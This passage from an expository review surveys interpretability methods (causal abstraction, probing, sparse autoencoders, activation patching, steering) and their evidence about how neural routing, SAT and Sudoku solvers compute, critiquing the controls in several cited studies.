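They therefore also trained transformers on written examples of the DPLL procedure. On formulas with as many variables as those in training, the networks gave the right answer in at least 99.1% of cases. Their steps were less reliable than their answers. In one test, 99.81% of the answers were correct but only 86.06% of the runs followed DPLL at every step, so in almost 14% of runs the network reached the right answer with at least one invalid step.

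Accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training, so the networks had not learned a version of DPLL that works at every size. Even a flawless sequence of written steps would not fully explain how a network works. The constructed network counts literals to deduce that z must be true, but another network could reach the same deduction without counting them.

### Can several algorithms pass the same tests?

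The main objection to algorithm-level explanations of trained networks is that more than one algorithm may pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues examined this by training networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, which is true when exactly one input is true.

A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "a but not b" and for "b but not a", and accept either. Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms on their network, and both achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Each algorithm also fitted in several places in the network.

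Starting from the network instead of an algorithm led to the same difficulty. Many different subsets of the neurons could compute XOR on their own, and each subset allowed several interpretations of what its neurons represent.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general objection. Aligning a network with an algorithm requires translating activations into the algorithm's variables, and the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated this translation may be. The paper proves that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network.

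Two of these assumptions help explain the result. Different inputs must produce different activations, and for every possible output, each layer must have activations that produce it. Intuitively, a sufficiently complex translation can then identify the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm itself, and select new activations that produce the required output. The algorithm then passes every test because of computation done by the translation.

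Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on language models with random weights. The task was to identify who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Untrained models cannot do the task, yet the alignment reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. On the hierarchical equality task, complex translations scored over 80% for networks with random weights.

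### Replies to the objection

One reply is to allow only simple translations, usually linear ones. Suppose one program stores a positive number x, another stores 1/x, and both then calculate the same result. Interchange interventions cannot distinguish the programs, because each stored value determines the other. Palumbo and colleagues note that requiring a linear translation does distinguish them, because a linear function of x equals 1/x for at most two values of x.

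Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof does not apply to linear translations. However, allowing only linear translations assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that some networks store some of it in other ways. A linear test could therefore reject a correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

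Their experiments suggest a partial solution. As a language model's training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect score. We can therefore fit the same kind of translation to an untrained copy of the solver as a control. If an algorithm fits both copies equally well, its score is not evidence that the trained network learned it. This control does not help us choose between two algorithms that both fit only the trained copy, as could happen with XOR.

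Another reply is that we may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people change it. In the five-city example, an engineer who wants to know where the van will go next can use any description that reliably predicts it. This view is less helpful for repairing a network, because two explanations may point to different neurons.

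Some explanations that look like rivals are compatible. "The solver compares distances and takes the smallest" and "the solver scans the distances from left to right and remembers the smallest so far" can both be true, because the second only adds detail. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by comparing only explanations that share the same purpose and the same approach to simplification, so their results do not come from counting compatible explanations as rivals.

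Researchers can also demand more evidence. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail, whereas a routing solver can face an unlimited number of maps. More varied tests should rule out more algorithms, although nobody has shown that only one would remain. Palumbo and colleagues compared internal states as well as final answers, which exposed the weaknesses in their account of the 34 neurons.

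Their tests still depend on what counts as a match. In a network trained on addition modulo 113, they tested an existing explanation that involves sines and cosines. One step matched perfectly when they treated internal states with the same later effects as equal, but it failed on every input when they instead rounded the values to one decimal place. Anyone who claims that a network follows an algorithm therefore has to specify the permitted translations and the standard for a match as well as the score.

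## Evidence from reading a solver's internal representations

An algorithm stores quantities and operates on them, so one way to look for an algorithm in a network is to look for those quantities. For example, if a routing solver follows nearest neighbour, its activations should contain distances. Researchers look for such quantities with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. They also track how a solver's activations change while it works on an instance.

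### How a linear probe works

A probe is a simple model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, describe three stages:

1. Run the trained network on many inputs, without changing its weights, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train the probe to predict the quantity from these activations.
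3. Measure how well the probe predicts the quantity on new inputs.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant: prediction = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations. For a yes-or-no question, another function turns this sum into a probability. When the probe predicts a number, such as a distance, its accuracy is usually measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

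Researchers usually keep probes simple because a more powerful probe might do the calculation itself. They restrict translations in causal abstraction for the same reason. Suppose two cities lie on a line, each at position 0 or 1, and a network only passes on their positions a and b. The distance between them is 1 if the positions differ and 0 otherwise. A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c, which can't give the right distance for all four pairs of positions. Its predictions for (0, 1) and (1, 0) always have the same total as its predictions for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the true totals are 2 and 0. The best linear probe therefore predicts 0.5 every time and has an R² of 0. If we also give the probe the product ab, it can compute a + b − 2ab, which is always right. The network hasn't changed, so the improvement comes entirely from the probe.

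### Which controls does a probe need?

Success on the training examples means little. With 128 activations per example, a linear probe can usually fit any set of yes-or-no labels for up to 129 examples. Even on new inputs, a good score needs several comparisons:

- Raw inputs: if the same probe does equally well on the inputs, the network has not made the quantity any easier to read.
- An untrained network: random layers also mix the inputs, which can make a quantity readable before any learning.
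- Random labels: if the probe still succeeds, something is wrong with the test.
- Related quantities: the probe may be detecting something simpler that usually accompanies the quantity of interest.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, used two of these controls on MatNet, a solver for maps where the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. The probe's R² was about 0.5 for the correct distance, 0.25 for the distance in the opposite direction, and −0.02 for random distances. MatNet's vectors therefore contain information about distance, but some of the score reflects roughly how far apart two cities are, regardless of direction.

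### Distances in three routing solvers

Zhang and colleagues' main experiments examined AM, POMO and LEHD. From each of 10,000 maps, they took the vectors of the current city and a random unvisited city, and they trained a linear probe to predict the distance between the two cities from these vectors. In a second version, they also gave the probe the products of corresponding numbers in the two vectors, because the decoders of AM and POMO multiply vectors this way to score cities.

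The table gives results for 20-city maps. Its last two columns are for a second task, in which the probe must distinguish a good next move from a short-sighted one.

| Vectors | Distance, R² | Distance with products, R² | Good move, AUROC | Good move with products, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM, before any attention layer | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| AM, last encoder layer | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
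| POMO, last encoder layer | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| LEHD, last decoder layer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The first row is a raw-input control, since its vectors are a linear transformation of the coordinates. With products, these vectors already give an R² of 0.71, so POMO's 0.79 is a modest improvement. Distances are easier to read from earlier layers. On 100-city maps, the R² with products was 0.99 after the first encoder layer of both AM and POMO, and fell to 0.97 in AM and 0.90 in POMO by the last layer.

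LEHD does well without products because it recomputes every unvisited city's vector at each step using the current city, so a single vector can store the distance between its city and the current one. For the distance between two unvisited cities, the R² was only 0.09. LEHD therefore makes only the distances relevant to its next move easy to read.

### Can a probe detect short-sighted choices?

For the second task, Zhang and colleagues solved each map exactly and also built a tour with a nearest-neighbour rule. At a step where the two tours diverged, they labelled the optimal tour's move a positive example and the move to the nearest city a negative one. They confirmed the labels by solving the map twice more, once with the nearest-neighbour move forced and once with the optimal move forbidden, and checking that the tour got longer both times.

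All three networks scored well above the 0.5 expected by chance, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks have learned to avoid short-sighted decisions. However, the nearest unvisited city is always the negative example and never a positive one, so a probe could succeed by recognizing that city and rejecting it. The probe might therefore score well even on a completely short-sighted solver that always moves to the nearest city, because that solver's vectors might also mark which city is nearest.

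A control that used only the distance between the two cities scored 0.64, which Zhang and colleagues describe as close to chance. But that distance alone does not show whether another city is closer. Including steps where the nearest city is also the best choice would help determine whether the solver's representations encode which moves are good or which city is nearest.

The probe's score on LEHD is also less surprising because LEHD rates each city by a weighted sum of the numbers in the city's final vector, the same kind of formula that a linear probe uses. Since LEHD usually chooses well, a probe on these vectors can do well by recovering LEHD's decision, without revealing why LEHD made it.

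### Which activations carry the information?

Zhang and colleagues developed coefficient-significance probing to locate the information. They fit a linear probe to the 256 numbers in the two cities' vectors and rank the numbers by the size of their coefficients. They then test whether each coefficient differs from zero by more than chance would explain, correcting for testing 256 coefficients at once.

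For LEHD, entry 31 in the candidate city's vector had the largest coefficient for both tasks, on both 20-city and 100-city maps. Entry 97 had the second-largest for recognizing good moves. For AM and POMO, the entries with the largest coefficients changed with map size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network generalizes well when it keeps the same knowledge in the same places.

Three networks are a small sample for such a conclusion, and a coefficient depends on an activation's scale as well as its importance. If an activation were twice as large on every map, its coefficient would halve even though the activation carried the same information. The rankings for AM and POMO may also be unreliable because their probes for distance fit poorly without product terms. When Zhang and colleagues moved AM from 20 to 21 cities, only two of its top five activations for distance stayed in the top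 five, and one of them changed sign.

The evidence for numbers 31 and 97 is stronger because Zhang and colleagues also altered LEHD's final vectors on 100-city maps.

| Change to LEHD's final vectors | Optimality gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| Keep only 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Keep only 32 and 97 | 0.75% |
| Keep only 21 and 123 | 183.80% |
| Set 31 and 97 to zero | 60.43% |

LEHD's choices clearly depend on these two numbers. But the final vectors come after six decoder layers, just before the weighted sum that gives each city's score. The result shows that these vectors encode the decision, but not how the layers compute it.

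Zhang and colleagues used the finding to modify LEHD's training, adding a penalty that pushes most numbers in the final vectors towards zero. The weakest penalty reduced the gap at 1,000 cities from 3.17% to 2.87%, and on a standard set of benchmark maps from 5.26% to 4.94%. The same penalty slightly raised the gap at 200 cities, where one 100 times stronger worked best. The strongest penalty raised the benchmark gap to 8.61%. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Such a penalty might also improve generalization for reasons unrelated to the probing results.

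### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher using a probe has to decide in advance which quantity to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in the activations, which the researcher interprets afterward. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions.

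A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these directions. Narad and colleagues used a version that processes a city's vector x as follows:

1. Calculate a value for every feature in a large dictionary: z = W₁x + b₁.
2. Keep the k largest values and set the others to zero.
3. Use the remaining values to rebuild the vector: x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to bring x̂ close to x, with a penalty on large feature values. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector (3, 3) could be three times the first plus three times the second, or three times the third. If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder has to use the third.

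### Boundaries, clusters and separators

Narad and colleagues trained an AM-style solver on 100-city maps, where its tours were about 99% optimal. They then fitted sparse autoencoders to the encoder's final vectors from 100,000 maps. The autoencoder they chose had four times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, with a tenth of the features active at once. To interpret a feature, they overlaid ten maps and coloured each city by the feature's value.

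Three types of feature kept appearing:

- Boundary features respond to cities on the convex hull, the outermost cities that a rubber band stretched around the map would touch.
- Cluster features respond to cities in dense areas.
- Separator features divide the map along a line or curve.

These features could be useful to a solver. For instance, the shortest tour always visits the cities on the convex hull in their order around the hull. But Narad and colleagues tried 24 settings and chose one partly for how interpretable its features looked, so it is less surprising that they found interpretable features. They say this way of choosing settings needs more systematic evaluation.

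The features may also be simpler than their names suggest. On evenly scattered maps, cities on the convex hull lie near the edges of the square, so a feature that responds only to position would look much like a convex hull feature in the overlaid maps. Placing all the cities near the centre would distinguish the two. A feature that separates cities along a straight line could be even simpler, since it requires only a weighted sum of the two coordinates and a cut-off. Fitting an autoencoder to the activations of an untrained encoder would show how many of these patterns appear without learning.

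Narad and colleagues describe their analysis as primarily correlational. It does not show that any feature causes the solver to choose a particular city or shortens its tours, and they leave tests of these effects to future work.

### How NeuroSAT reaches an assignment

Satisfiability is a clearer case because anyone can check a decoded assignment against the formula. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT to classify formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, using labels that contained no satisfying assignments. Each satisfiable formula was paired with an unsatisfiable one that differed in a single literal, so the network could not classify them from crude statistics.

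NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with a node for every literal and every clause. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or y)" has four literal nodes (x, not x, y and not y) and two clause nodes. Each node has a vector of 128 numbers, which the network updates over many rounds of message passing:

1. Each clause adds up messages from its literals and updates its vector.
2. Each literal adds up messages from its clauses, also receives the vector of its negation, and updates its own vector.

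After the last round, NeuroSAT converts each literal's vector into a vote, and the average vote determines the answer. On formulas with 40 variables and almost 200 clauses, the network was right 85% of the time after 26 rounds.

On formulas that NeuroSAT correctly identifies as satisfiable, almost every literal votes weakly for "unsatisfiable" for the first several rounds. Then a few scattered literals change their votes, and suddenly nearly all the literals vote strongly for "satisfiable". After that, the vectors almost stop changing.

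At this point, the literals' vectors form two clusters. Selsam and colleagues separated them with k-means, a clustering method that uses no labels. They set the literals in one cluster to true and the others to false, then tried the reverse. One of the two assignments worked for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. Forty variables allow about a trillion assignments, so two random guesses could hardly succeed this often. The method also uses no trained probe that could have solved the formula itself.

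NeuroSAT almost never calls an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, and its votes for "unsatisfiable" always stay weak. Selsam and colleagues infer that it searches for a satisfying assignment and answers "satisfiable" only once it has found one. The evidence for this is good, but it shows little about how the search proceeds. In their two-dimensional plots, true and false literals remain mixed until the sudden change, but the full 128-dimensional vectors could separate them earlier.

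### Does NeuroSAT run a known algorithm?

*Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) compares NeuroSAT with semidefinite programming and belief propagation, two classical approaches to satisfiability.

Semidefinite programming replaces each true-or-false variable with a vector of length 1 and adds a vector t that stands for "true". In the simplest version, with two literals per clause, the clause "x or y" contributes

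(3 + x·t + y·t − x·y) / 4.

If every vector must equal t or −t, this is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. For "(x or y) and (not x or y)", the two clauses contribute a total of 1.5 + (y·t)/2. The total is highest, at 2, when y points the same way as t. It does not depend on x, which matches the formula's logic. In general, a solver gradually turns all the vectors to raise the total, then sets each variable to true or false according to which side of t its vector lies on.

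Belief propagation estimates how likely each variable is to be true in a satisfying assignment. It passes messages between variables and clauses, and the estimates are exact if the graph connecting them has no loops. A procedure called decimation then fixes the values of the variables with the most certain estimates, simplifies the formula and runs belief propagation again.

Hůla and colleagues ran a simplified NeuroSAT on several hundred formulas with two literals per clause and calculated the semidefinite total from its vectors after each round. They report that the total rises over the rounds. The vectors for true literals in different formulas also end up close to a common average vector, which can serve as t.

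The comparison led to better results. With one starting point, the network solved 80% of 5,000 satisfiable formulas with 40 variables. Using 32 random starting points, as one might for a semidefinite solver, raised this to 89.1%. Using 16 starting points and one round of decimation raised it to 94%.

These results show that NeuroSAT resembles the two algorithms, which is much weaker than showing that it executes either one. The semidefinite total is highest when every clause is true, so any method that gradually approaches a satisfying assignment and stores it as two opposite clusters will tend to raise the total. A program that flips one variable at a time could also raise it. Decimation can help any method that ranks variables by certainty. The resemblance to belief propagation also arises partly because NeuroSAT was designed to pass messages between literals and clauses.

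To show that NeuroSAT runs semidefinite programming or belief propagation, researchers would have to predict its next update. They could calculate how either method would change the current values and check whether NeuroSAT's vectors change in the same way. Hůla and colleagues say the precise mechanism behind these updates is still unknown.

### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

Sudoku is a constraint problem on a 9 × 9 grid, where every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit exactly once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on the written steps of a conventional solver, including its wrong guesses. The transformer solved 97.5% of test puzzles.

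They trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the marker that follows the initial digits.

| Question | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | About 0.8 |
| Could this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | 1.0 |
| Does this row, column or box already contain this digit? | 243 | 1.0 |

Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the network organizes the board by rows, columns and boxes instead of by cell. They also compared the weights of different cells' probes for the same possible digit. The similarity was about 0.33 for two cells that share a row, column or box, 0.65 for cells that share two of these, and near zero for cells that share none. This is roughly what we would expect if each cell's probe combined three equal parts, for its row, column and box. However, the rules of Sudoku explain part of this pattern. A digit can go in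 a cell only if the row, column and box all lack it, so an accurate probe has to combine these three facts.

The 0.8 for single cells does not show that the network lacks this information. The initial digits appear earlier in the input, where later layers can still access them, so the marker does not need a complete copy. Limited space may also matter, because the marker's activations are 576 numbers, more than the 243 facts about rows, columns and boxes but fewer than the 729 possible combinations of cell and digit.

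Some attention heads appear to check the constraints. Each attends mainly to one area, such as a box or three neighbouring columns, and lowers the scores of digits already present there while raising those of missing digits. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of three such heads with its average, the scores of illegal moves rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the area that each head covers and fell slightly in a comparison area.

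They also changed the activations to indicate that the network's top-ranked digit was already in the cell's row, column and box. Making this edit at the fourth layer, where these facts become readable, changed the top-ranked digit in 99% of cases. The edit also had a large effect at earlier layers, but this does not prove that those layers store or use these facts. Transformer layers add to the existing activations, so an early edit can persist until a later layer uses it.

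In the last layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each respond when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by about 3, and the correct digit scores highest because earlier layers have already ranked it first. Disabling the neurons for a cell lowered the probability of the correct move by 0.59 on average. Together with the attention heads, these neurons explain one common deduction in fair detail, but they don't explain how the network guesses and backtracks, or how the heads select the area they attend to.

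### When does a recursive solver finish?

Other Sudoku networks apply the same layers repeatedly to an internal state. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied two such networks, one with attention and one without, on 1,000 hard puzzles. Both normally stop after 16 steps, but the study extended the runs to 512.

| Network | Solved by step 16 | Solved by step 512 |
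|---|---|---|
| With attention | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| Without attention | 74.4% | 91.9% |

More than two-thirds of the apparent failures at step 16 were therefore unfinished computations. Probing such a network at a fixed step will mix states that already hold a solution with states that do not.

Krishna and colleagues aligned the runs by the step at which each puzzle was first solved and measured how much the state changed between steps. For puzzles that the attention network solved after step 16, the median change in one of the state's two parts jumped from 24% of that part's size to 88% at the solving step, then fell more than tenfold. Earlier steps also changed the proposed grid, but changed the state much less. Of the 875 puzzles that this network solved, 859 stayed solved at every later step, and the other 16 were solved again by step 512.

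A finished state is stable only in some directions. At step 512, a tiny push along the attention network's own direction of movement typically shrank to about 30% of its size or less in one step. A push in the most sensitive direction grew about 27-fold. After 16 steps, such a push had shrunk to about a tenth of its original size in the attention network but was still almost twice its original size in the other network.

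These measurements concern the stopping rule, one part of an algorithm-level explanation. They show that both networks settle once they reach a solution, without receiving any signal that the grid is correct. They do not show which deductions the networks make along the way. Many iterative methods slow down as they reach a solution, so settling alone does not identify the algorithm. The detailed analysis covers only a few trained networks and one kind of puzzle.

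### Readable information may go unused

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. For instance, a probe might identify the current city perfectly in a solver that follows the leftmost rule described earlier, even though that rule ignores the current city.

Zhang and colleagues found a possible case in LEHD. Dimension 126 of its final vectors had the largest probe coefficient outside the two key dimensions, but setting it to zero raised the gap only from 0.57% to 0.60%. On delivery problems, they also probed whether two customers belong on the same route in a near-optimal plan. With 100 customers and product terms included in the probe, AM had the highest AUROC of the three networks (0.93), although it is not the best solver.

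Language models show a similar gap between the information in their activations and the answers they give. Da Ros and colleagues prompted five models to report features of combinatorial problems and also probed their activations. The probes partly recovered features that the models did not report correctly. This gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear.

Even if a network does use a quantity, that may be consistent with many procedures. A nearest-neighbour or look-ahead procedure could use the distances that Zhang and colleagues found in LEHD. A sweeping rule is also possible, because the same vectors may contain angles.

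## Evidence from changing a solver's internal representations

A probe can read information from a solver's activations even if the solver doesn't use it. To test whether the solver does, researchers change the activations that carry the information and check whether the solver's choices change.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Almost any large disturbance changes a network's output, so each kind of intervention needs a control, usually a change of similar size that should not matter.

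| Intervention | What researchers do | What an effect suggests | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Replace activations with zero or with their average | The solver needs information stored there | Ablate other activations |
| Activation patching | Replace activations with those from another run | These activations carry something that differs between the two runs | Patch unrelated activations from the same run |
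| Steering | Add a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations | Moving along this direction pushes the output a certain way | Add a random direction of the same length |

Overwriting the stored current city in the earlier five-city example was activation patching. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing" among its other names, and warn of pitfalls in choosing how to measure its effect. Suppose a solver is choosing between two cities, and an intervention cuts the higher-scoring city's lead before the softmax from 8 points to 4. That city's probability falls only from 99.97% to 98.2%, so a researcher who looks only at probabilities could miss a large effect.

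Finding no effect can also mislead, because two parts of a network may do the same job and either can compensate when the other is disrupted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining tests. Patching a proposed circuit should restore the behaviour, ablating it should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and these results should hold on new examples.

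### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can also create activations that the network would never produce on a real input. Suppose a layer has two activations, and real inputs always put them within distance 1 of the origin. Real inputs can produce both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we copy the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that exhaustively patching individual activation values produces points outside the normal activations, for almost any shape that those activations might form. They also found that three popular intervention methods all moved activations away from their normal distribution.

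The harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the next layer only adds the two activations together, changing (1, 0) to (3, −2) has no effect on later layers, because both pairs sum to 1. But unusual activations may switch on a pathway that is inactive on real inputs and happens to produce the predicted output. The experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Grant and colleagues constructed small examples of this problem. They propose adding a penalty that keeps altered activations close to normal ones, and they regard it as a first step.

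### Do AM and POMO sweep around the start city?

Askari and colleagues combine probes with all three interventions to study AM, POMO and LEHD, but they base their account of AM and POMO mainly on the shape of the tours, which they measure in two ways.

Askari and colleagues measure the angle between two lines from the start city, one to the second city on the tour and one to the current city. They record this angle at each step after the second city and average it over many maps. The average falls as POMO builds its tours, which indicates clockwise movement, and rises for AM, which indicates anticlockwise movement. LEHD shows no clear tendency in either direction.

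The depth measure groups cities into layers. The cities on the convex hull form the outermost layer, the hull of the remaining cities forms the next, and so on. An oscillation is a trip from the outermost band of layers to a layer more than halfway in and back. AM and POMO make more of these trips than LEHD, and the difference grows on larger maps.

Together, the measures suggest that AM and POMO go around the map in a fixed direction while moving in and out. The average angle is weaker evidence about LEHD. A tour has the same length in both directions, so a solver could sweep around every map but go clockwise on half of them and anticlockwise on the other half, which would keep its average angle near zero.

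AM and POMO also don't seem to follow an exact sweeping rule. Such a rule would give the same tour from the same starting city however we rotated the map. Askari and colleagues tested each map at six rotations and compared the best and worst optimality gaps. On evenly scattered 100-city maps, the average difference was 4.84 percentage points for AM, 1.71 for POMO and 1.03 for LEHD. AM chooses its own starting city, which may explain some of its sensitivity to rotation.

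The direction of AM's sweep also varies with the problem, so its architecture alone does not determine it. AM usually sweeps anticlockwise but has a mild clockwise tendency on delivery problems, where POMO still sweeps clockwise.

### Retraining on clustered maps

To test whether the sweeping pattern came from the architecture alone, Askari and colleagues retrained the solvers on maps where cities form clusters. The retrained POMO still moved clockwise, but it now made its in-and-out trips inside one cluster before moving to the next. This suggests that the training data shape at least part of the pattern.

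The retraining also changed the optimality gaps:

| Solver and training maps | 100 cities, even | 100 cities, clustered | 500 cities, even | 500 cities, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, even | 0.85% | 7.00% | 34.01% | 43.54% |
| POMO, clustered | 3.18% | 2.61% | 24.56% | 24.71% |
| LEHD, even | 0.57% | 1.49% | 1.62% | 5.41% |
| LEHD, clustered | 0.85% | 0.45% | 1.36% | 1.91% |

Training on clustered maps helped both solvers on large maps, whether clustered or evenly scattered, but made them worse on evenly scattered maps of 100 cities. Askari and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a solver to split a map into regions and solve them one at a time. They call this a hypothesis about behaviour and did not test it inside the network.

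The shortest tour always visits the cities on the convex hull in their order around it, but keeping this order does not guarantee a short tour. On evenly scattered 500-city maps, AM broke the order only 0.96% of the time, compared with 15.26% for LEHD, yet AM's optimality gap was 20.95% and LEHD's was 1.62%.

### Can probes read LEHD's next few cities?

Askari and colleagues found a clue to how LEHD works in its attention weights. The current city attends strongly to the next city LEHD will add to the route and to several it will add soon afterwards.

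They then trained linear probes to predict these later cities. For each number of steps ahead, a probe scores every unvisited city from that city's vector and predicts the one with the highest score. A prediction is correct if it matches the city LEHD chooses at that step, even if that choice is poor.

The table shows the accuracy of probes on LEHD's fifth decoder layer for 100-city maps. The last row includes only steps where LEHD's next move is not to the nearest unvisited city.

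| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 95.6% | 86.0% | 58.1% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 16.7% |
| Next move is not the nearest city | 83.4% | 68.4% | 39.4% | 30.1% | 19.7% | 15.2% |

In the sixth and last layer, the probe predicts the city two steps ahead with 82.4% accuracy. Similar probes on AM and POMO predict the next city well but later cities much less accurately. Predicting the next city correctly means little for any of the three solvers, because each already scores its next city with a linear formula on the vectors that the probe reads.

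Askari and colleagues conclude that LEHD looks four or five steps ahead. The evidence is strong for two steps and weaker for five. Over a whole 100-city tour, a random guess five steps ahead would be right about 3% of the time, so the 22.4% accuracy at five steps is much better than chance. But LEHD usually visits nearby cities soon, and if the right city were always among the five nearest, a random guess among those five would be right 20% of the time.

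The last row of the table does not fully exclude this explanation. When LEHD skips the nearest city, it may well go there on the next move, so a probe that favours nearby cities could still succeed two steps ahead. A better control would be to give the same probe only the distances from the current city and measure its accuracy.

### Steering towards the runner-up

To test whether LEHD uses this information, Askari and colleagues steered the vectors of later cities on an alternative route:

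1. Find LEHD's favourite next city, a, and its second choice, a′.
2. Force the move to a′ and let LEHD continue, recording the next four cities.
3. Return to the original step and steer the vectors of those four cities, without changing the vectors of a or a′.
4. Let LEHD score a and a′ again.

Each steered vector r becomes r + αw/‖w‖², where w is the weight vector of the probe for that number of steps ahead. This raises the probe's score for the city by exactly α. With α = 5, the cities after a′ therefore look much more like cities LEHD is about to visit.

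The experiments measure how much steering changes the score of a′ minus the score of a. On 100-city maps, steering shifted this difference in favor of a′. Steering in random directions of the same length had almost no effect, nor did steering cities at other distances along the route. On delivery problems, steering again had a larger effect than both controls.

This is good evidence that the vectors of later cities influence the immediate choice, but the influence may be too weak to change it. Suppose a scores 6 and a′ scores 5, and steering changes the scores to 5.8 and 5.6. The difference has moved by 0.8 towards a′, but LEHD still goes to a.

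Askari and colleagues also checked whether steering pushed the vectors too far. At α = 5, it changed each vector by about 25% of its length, and the cosine similarity with the original was 0.97. At α = 10, the change was about 50%. These figures compare each vector only with its own earlier value, not with the range of values that LEHD produces on real maps. Random directions of the same length had little effect, which is some evidence that steering did not push the vectors too far, but the probe's direction might still have activated an unusual pathway.

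Another experiment avoids this problem by moving the cities themselves. At steps where a′ had a probability above 20%, Askari and colleagues moved the cities that follow it on the route closer together. This shifted LEHD towards choosing a′, but shifted POMO much less. Moving those cities in random directions, or moving a city much later on the route, had no meaningful effect on LEHD.

Pushing the cities apart had no meaningful effect either, which is harder to explain. A solver that compares the lengths of the two routes should respond to both changes. Perhaps LEHD would visit the spread-out cities in a different order, so the alternative route would not get much worse.

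### What happens when the start city changes?

LEHD's route also has to return to the city where it began. To compare the roles of the current and start cities, Askari and colleagues replaced each one's vector with an average over many maps. Replacing the current city's vector reduced the probability of LEHD's original choice far more than replacing the start city's.

They then replaced the start city's vector with that of another city already on the route, called the donor. The result depended mainly on direction. A donor in a very different direction from the current city reduced the probability of the original choice more than one in a similar direction but at a different distance.

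They compared the order of the remaining cities with and without the patch. Forward similarity is the length of the longest list of cities that both tours visit in the same order, divided by the number of cities. For example, B–C–D–E and C–B–D–E share the list B–D–E, so their similarity is 0.75. Reverse similarity is the same measure, calculated after reversing the original order.

| Angle between start city and donor | Forward, LEHD | Forward, POMO | Reverse, LEHD | Reverse, POMO |
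|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°–30° | 0.769 | 0.963 | 0.147 | 0.030 |
| 60°–90° | 0.612 | 0.965 | 0.302 | 0.036 |
| 120°–150° | 0.428 | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.042 |
| 150°–180° | 0.391 | 0.963 | 0.544 | 0.052 |

Every row describes patched tours, so the fall from 0.769 to 0.391 is a difference between donors. Without a patch, forward similarity would be 1. When the donor is almost opposite the start city, LEHD tends to visit the remaining cities in roughly the reverse order.

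LEHD clearly uses the start city, as we should expect from its training. Luo and colleagues used stretches of optimal tours to train it to find a short path from the current city to a given end. The patch in effect gives LEHD a different end, and turning around is then often the right answer. The patch is safe because the donor's vector belongs to a real city and LEHD was trained on this kind of task. But we could learn much the same by giving LEHD the remaining cities and a new end point as ordinary input.

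More surprisingly, replacing the start city's vector in POMO barely changes the order of the tour, and forward similarity stays near 0.96. The order would be expected to change if POMO chose each city by its angle around the start city. The sweep around the start city therefore describes POMO's tours better than it describes how POMO computes them. POMO may instead use the current city's position and the pattern of unvisited cities.

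AM behaves differently from both. The patch changed the order in which AM visited cities but did not reverse the tour. In steps 20 to 45, when AM had chosen its own starting city, its forward similarity fell from 0.626 to 0.380 as the angle grew, while its reverse similarity rose only from 0.159 to 0.261.

On delivery problems with 500 customers, patching the depot didn't reverse LEHD's routes either. Forward similarity fell from 0.496 to 0.115, while reverse similarity stayed between 0.107 and 0.126. POMO's routes were no longer stable, with forward similarities of 0.080 to 0.168. Askari and colleagues explain that the patch often sends the van to entirely different customers, which leaves little of the original route to compare.

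### Is LEHD a model predictive controller?

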